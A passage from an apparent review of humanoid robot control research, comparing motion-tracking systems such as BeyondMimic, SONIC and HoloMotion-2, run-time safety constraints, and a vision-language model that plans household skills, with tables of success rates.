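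The simulator then places a bottle where the wrist will be. A policy learns through reinforcement learning, with rewards for following the generated movement and lifting the bottle. The version of the policy for the physical robot no longer receives the generated movement as input, so it does not need the diffusion model after training.

Kalaria and colleagues compared this with policies that had only one of the two kinds of reward. They tested each in 1,000 random simulated environments:

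| Task | Detailed task reward only | Generated movement only | Movement and simple task reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up an object | 15.1% | 87.5% | 95.4% |
| Open a drawer | 24.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Open a door | 15.4% | 100% | 100% |
| Press a button | 99.8% | 99.1% | 99.3% |
| Jump | 0% | 100% | 100% |

Following the generated movement was enough for at least 96% success in all but the first of the study's eleven tasks. A good example of how to move seems to solve most of the problem, at least when the simulator places the object in exactly the right spot. Conditions were easier on the physical robot, which located the object only once, at the start, and kept its legs still in most of the tasks that involved objects. Kalaria and colleagues call BeyondMimic's guidance "coarse" and point out that it doesn't account for objects, but their own system needs a new policy for each task and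 can't yet combine skills. A follow-up paper, *DreamControl-v2*, still describes getting humanoids to handle objects robustly as an open problem.

SONIC and HoloMotion-2 use a second model to handle objects. It takes visual input from the scene and sends motion commands to the tracker. This second model learns each task from demonstrations in which a person controls the robot remotely.

| Task on a physical G1 | Tracker | Demonstrations | Trials | Success |
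|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put an apple on a plate | SONIC | 300 | 20 | 90% |
| Walk to a table and pick up one of two objects | SONIC | 3,900 | 40 | 85% |
| Open a bin with its pedal | SONIC | 200 | 10 | 70% |
| Pick up a can and put it in a pedal bin | SONIC | 1,000 | 10 | 60% |
| Put a drill in a box and carry it to a shelf | SONIC | 300 | 10 | 70% |
| Take water from a refrigerator | HoloMotion-2 | 700 | 20 | 80% |
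| Fetch and hand over clothes | HoloMotion-2 | 1,300 | 20 | 85% |

These are the most convincing results so far on tasks like the errand with the water bottle, but they are still far from dependable. The 80% success rate on the refrigerator task comes from only 20 trials, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 56% to 94%. Each task also took hundreds of demonstrations, so a user couldn't get the robot to do a new one just by naming it.

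### Enforcing limits at run time

A robot working near people and furniture also has to respect limits that its designers didn't anticipate. BeyondMimic can add a penalty for an obstacle to its cost function, but other terms can outweigh that penalty. *Constrained Whole-Body Tracking for Humanoid Robots* (Morton, Mohnot and Pavone, 2026) proposes a stricter method, ConstrainedMimic, which works with an existing tracker without retraining it.

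For each limit, an engineer defines a quantity h that is positive when the robot is safe, such as the distance between its hand and a table. The software then requires

rate of change of h ≥ −α × h

where α is a constant. With α = 5 per second, a hand 10 cm above the table may approach it at no more than 0.5 metres per second. At 2 cm, the limit is 0.1 metres per second. If the movement obeys this rule exactly, h never becomes negative.

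ConstrainedMimic can apply a rule to the reference motion before the tracking policy receives it, or to the motor commands afterwards. More than 1,000 times a second, it calculates the smallest change that satisfies the rule while disturbing the robot's contact with the ground as little as possible. In a test with a karate chop above a table, correcting only the reference was not enough because the policy overshot it. Correcting the motor commands kept the hand away from the table.

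In practice, the software may relax the rule when no command can satisfy every limit at once. The rule also covers only the present moment, which isn't enough to choose sensibly between different ways past an obstacle. Morton and colleagues give the example of a bar at head height, which a robot can pass by crouching or leaning backward. BeyondMimic has a similar difficulty with long walls.

ConstrainedMimic was tested with SONIC and TWIST2. BeyondMimic's policies also output joint targets, so the same kind of correction should be possible. However, a correction could push the robot into a state outside the diffusion model's training data. *Filter-Aware Fine-Tuning for Safe Humanoid Whole-Body Tracking* (2026) addresses a related problem by training a tracker to need smaller corrections.

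### A language model that chooses the skills

None of these methods plans what to do over several minutes. HomeBody, Huh and colleagues' system, uses a general-purpose vision-language model, GPT Astra, for this. The G1 first explores an unfamiliar kitchen, and HomeBody builds a simulated copy of the room from the robot's camera images and laser scans. The copy helps the model keep track of things that are out of sight.

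The model then calls skills from its library one at a time, and each skill returns a success or failure result. In one demonstration, a person asked for medicine that was in a closed drawer. The robot used its stored images to find the drawer, opened it and handed over the medicine. In another, it put coffee bags on the kitchen island and threw away spoiled cartons.

HomeBody needed no training data from that kitchen and no new policies, which is a major advantage over collecting hundreds of demonstrations for every task. However, it was shown handling only two requests in one room, which doesn't establish how often it works. It is also limited to the skills in its library, so someone may have to add a new one if a cupboard has a knob that must be turned.

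### Motor skills as a base layer

Liao and colleagues present BeyondMimic as "a practical foundation for advancing generalizable whole-body humanoid control". The argument for such a foundation is roughly that large AI models can already divide a household request into steps and recognise the objects involved, but they can't keep a robot upright, which requires new joint commands about fifty times a second. If a separate layer handles balance and footwork, the large model only has to specify where the robot should go and what it should do. Better AI models would then make the robot more capable without anyone retraining it to walk.

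HomeBody supports the first step of this argument, and SONIC provides good evidence for the last. SONIC tested what the second model should output. Across three tasks, the robot succeeded in an average of 68% of trials when the model produced SONIC's compact tokens, but only 27% when the model had to produce explicit body poses. With explicit poses, the robot never put the can in the bin. A large model seems to control a body much better when another layer fills in the details. Liu and colleagues make the same case by comparing the two layers to a brain and a cerebellum.

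This is a strong case for having a motor layer, but several systems could provide one. BeyondMimic's particular advantage is that users can give it goals nobody planned for, and combine them. For example, a user might want the robot to walk to the refrigerator, keep its right hand level and stay a metre away from the dog. SONIC's planner has no input for the dog, but BeyondMimic could include it through another cost function, provided something tracks the dog's position.

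BeyondMimic has no model of objects or hands, but it might still be able to handle objects if a second model supplied targets for the hands. SONIC and HoloMotion-2 also learned mainly to reproduce body movements, and their robots opened doors and bins because another model kept adjusting the commands based on the scene.

This reply is only partly convincing, because those systems give the body much more precise instructions than a typical cost function does. HoloMotion-2 can accept sparse goals, but its team used dense commands for the refrigerator and the clothes to make contact more precise. Loose goals may therefore be least useful when the robot touches something. A more thorough solution would be to include objects in the states that BeyondMimic predicts. That would require new training data, perhaps produced with DreamControl's method of placing objects to suit a generated movement.

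Another objection, which seems easier to overcome, is that people have to write the cost functions. A cost is often a single line of code, which a current language model can easily write. Choosing the weights and knowing whether the robot has learned a suitable movement are harder, but the language model could first try a cost in simulation, and HomeBody already builds a simulated copy of the room. None of the systems described here has tested this combination. Engineers could also prepare a fixed set of reliable costs, but this would make BeyondMimic much more like HomeBody's library and less open to new goals.

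The most serious objection is that a large tracker with a planner may make guidance unnecessary. Liao and colleagues chose a joint model partly because trackers failed when a planner gave them flawed movements. Trackers have since improved a great deal. SONIC completed 97.2% of more than 68,000 motions from an outside collection, many of them estimated from video, so it can evidently cope with imperfect references. Zhang and colleagues showed that further training can adapt a tracker to its planner on a real robot.

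Faster training strengthens this objection. Guidance is attractive because training on a new reward used to take hours. If it takes minutes, practising the task may be worth the wait. In a preliminary experiment, the SuperMimic team compared two ways of teaching a robot to follow speed and turning commands in simulation. A controller that practised the commands directly had a typical error of 16%, compared with 49% for one that learned them from recorded movements. The experiment didn't include BeyondMimic's guidance, but it suggests that practice helps even with a task as simple as walking at a given speed.

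Guidance still suits goals that change quickly, but it doesn't have to be part of a joint model. A user could guide a diffusion planner with the same cost functions and have a strong tracker carry out the planned motion. In 2025, Huang and colleagues found that this worked worse than a joint model for simulated characters, but they used an off-the-shelf tracker without extra training. Repeating their comparison with a tracker such as SONIC would fairly test whether BeyondMimic's joint model is still needed. For now, giving a robot new goals through cost functions looks more likely to last than BeyondMimic's joint model.

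### Which parts other researchers use

BeyondMimic's tracking recipe has spread quickly:

| Work | Use of BeyondMimic |
|---|---|
| SONIC | Adapts its training environment and follows its settings for the joints |
| SuperMimic | Uses its tracking reward, soft joints and most of its randomisation |
| OmniXtreme | Compares its results with a policy trained by the same method |
| MimicX | Uses the recipe as its baseline |

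These groups have also changed the method. SONIC and SuperMimic each train one policy for all motions and give it the last ten steps of sensor readings, whereas the only history BeyondMimic's policies receive is their previous action. SuperMimic also removes the penalty for self-contact and the random pushes, and gives the policy ten future frames of the reference. The basic formulation has lasted: a few simple rewards and the same settings work for very different movements. *Holosoma-Tracker* (2026), which cites BeyondMimic, now provides an open alternative for the G1 with trained policies as well as code.

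The guided diffusion model has had much less direct influence, and none of the systems compared here reuses it. PredActor is the most similar. Liu and colleagues describe it as also predicting states and actions together so that a user can guide the trajectory. HoloMotion-2 also predicts both together, but instead of guidance it uses goals that it learned to follow in training. Even SuperMimic, from BeyondMimic's lead author, builds on the tracking recipe and trains its controls for new tasks by other means.

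Part of the difference in uptake may be because the team's main code release covers only tracking. A tracker is also useful to almost anyone who works with humanoids, while guidance matters only to those who want to set new goals at run time. The low uptake of guidance is therefore weak evidence that it works badly, but it means that almost everything known about its performance still comes from the team that built it.
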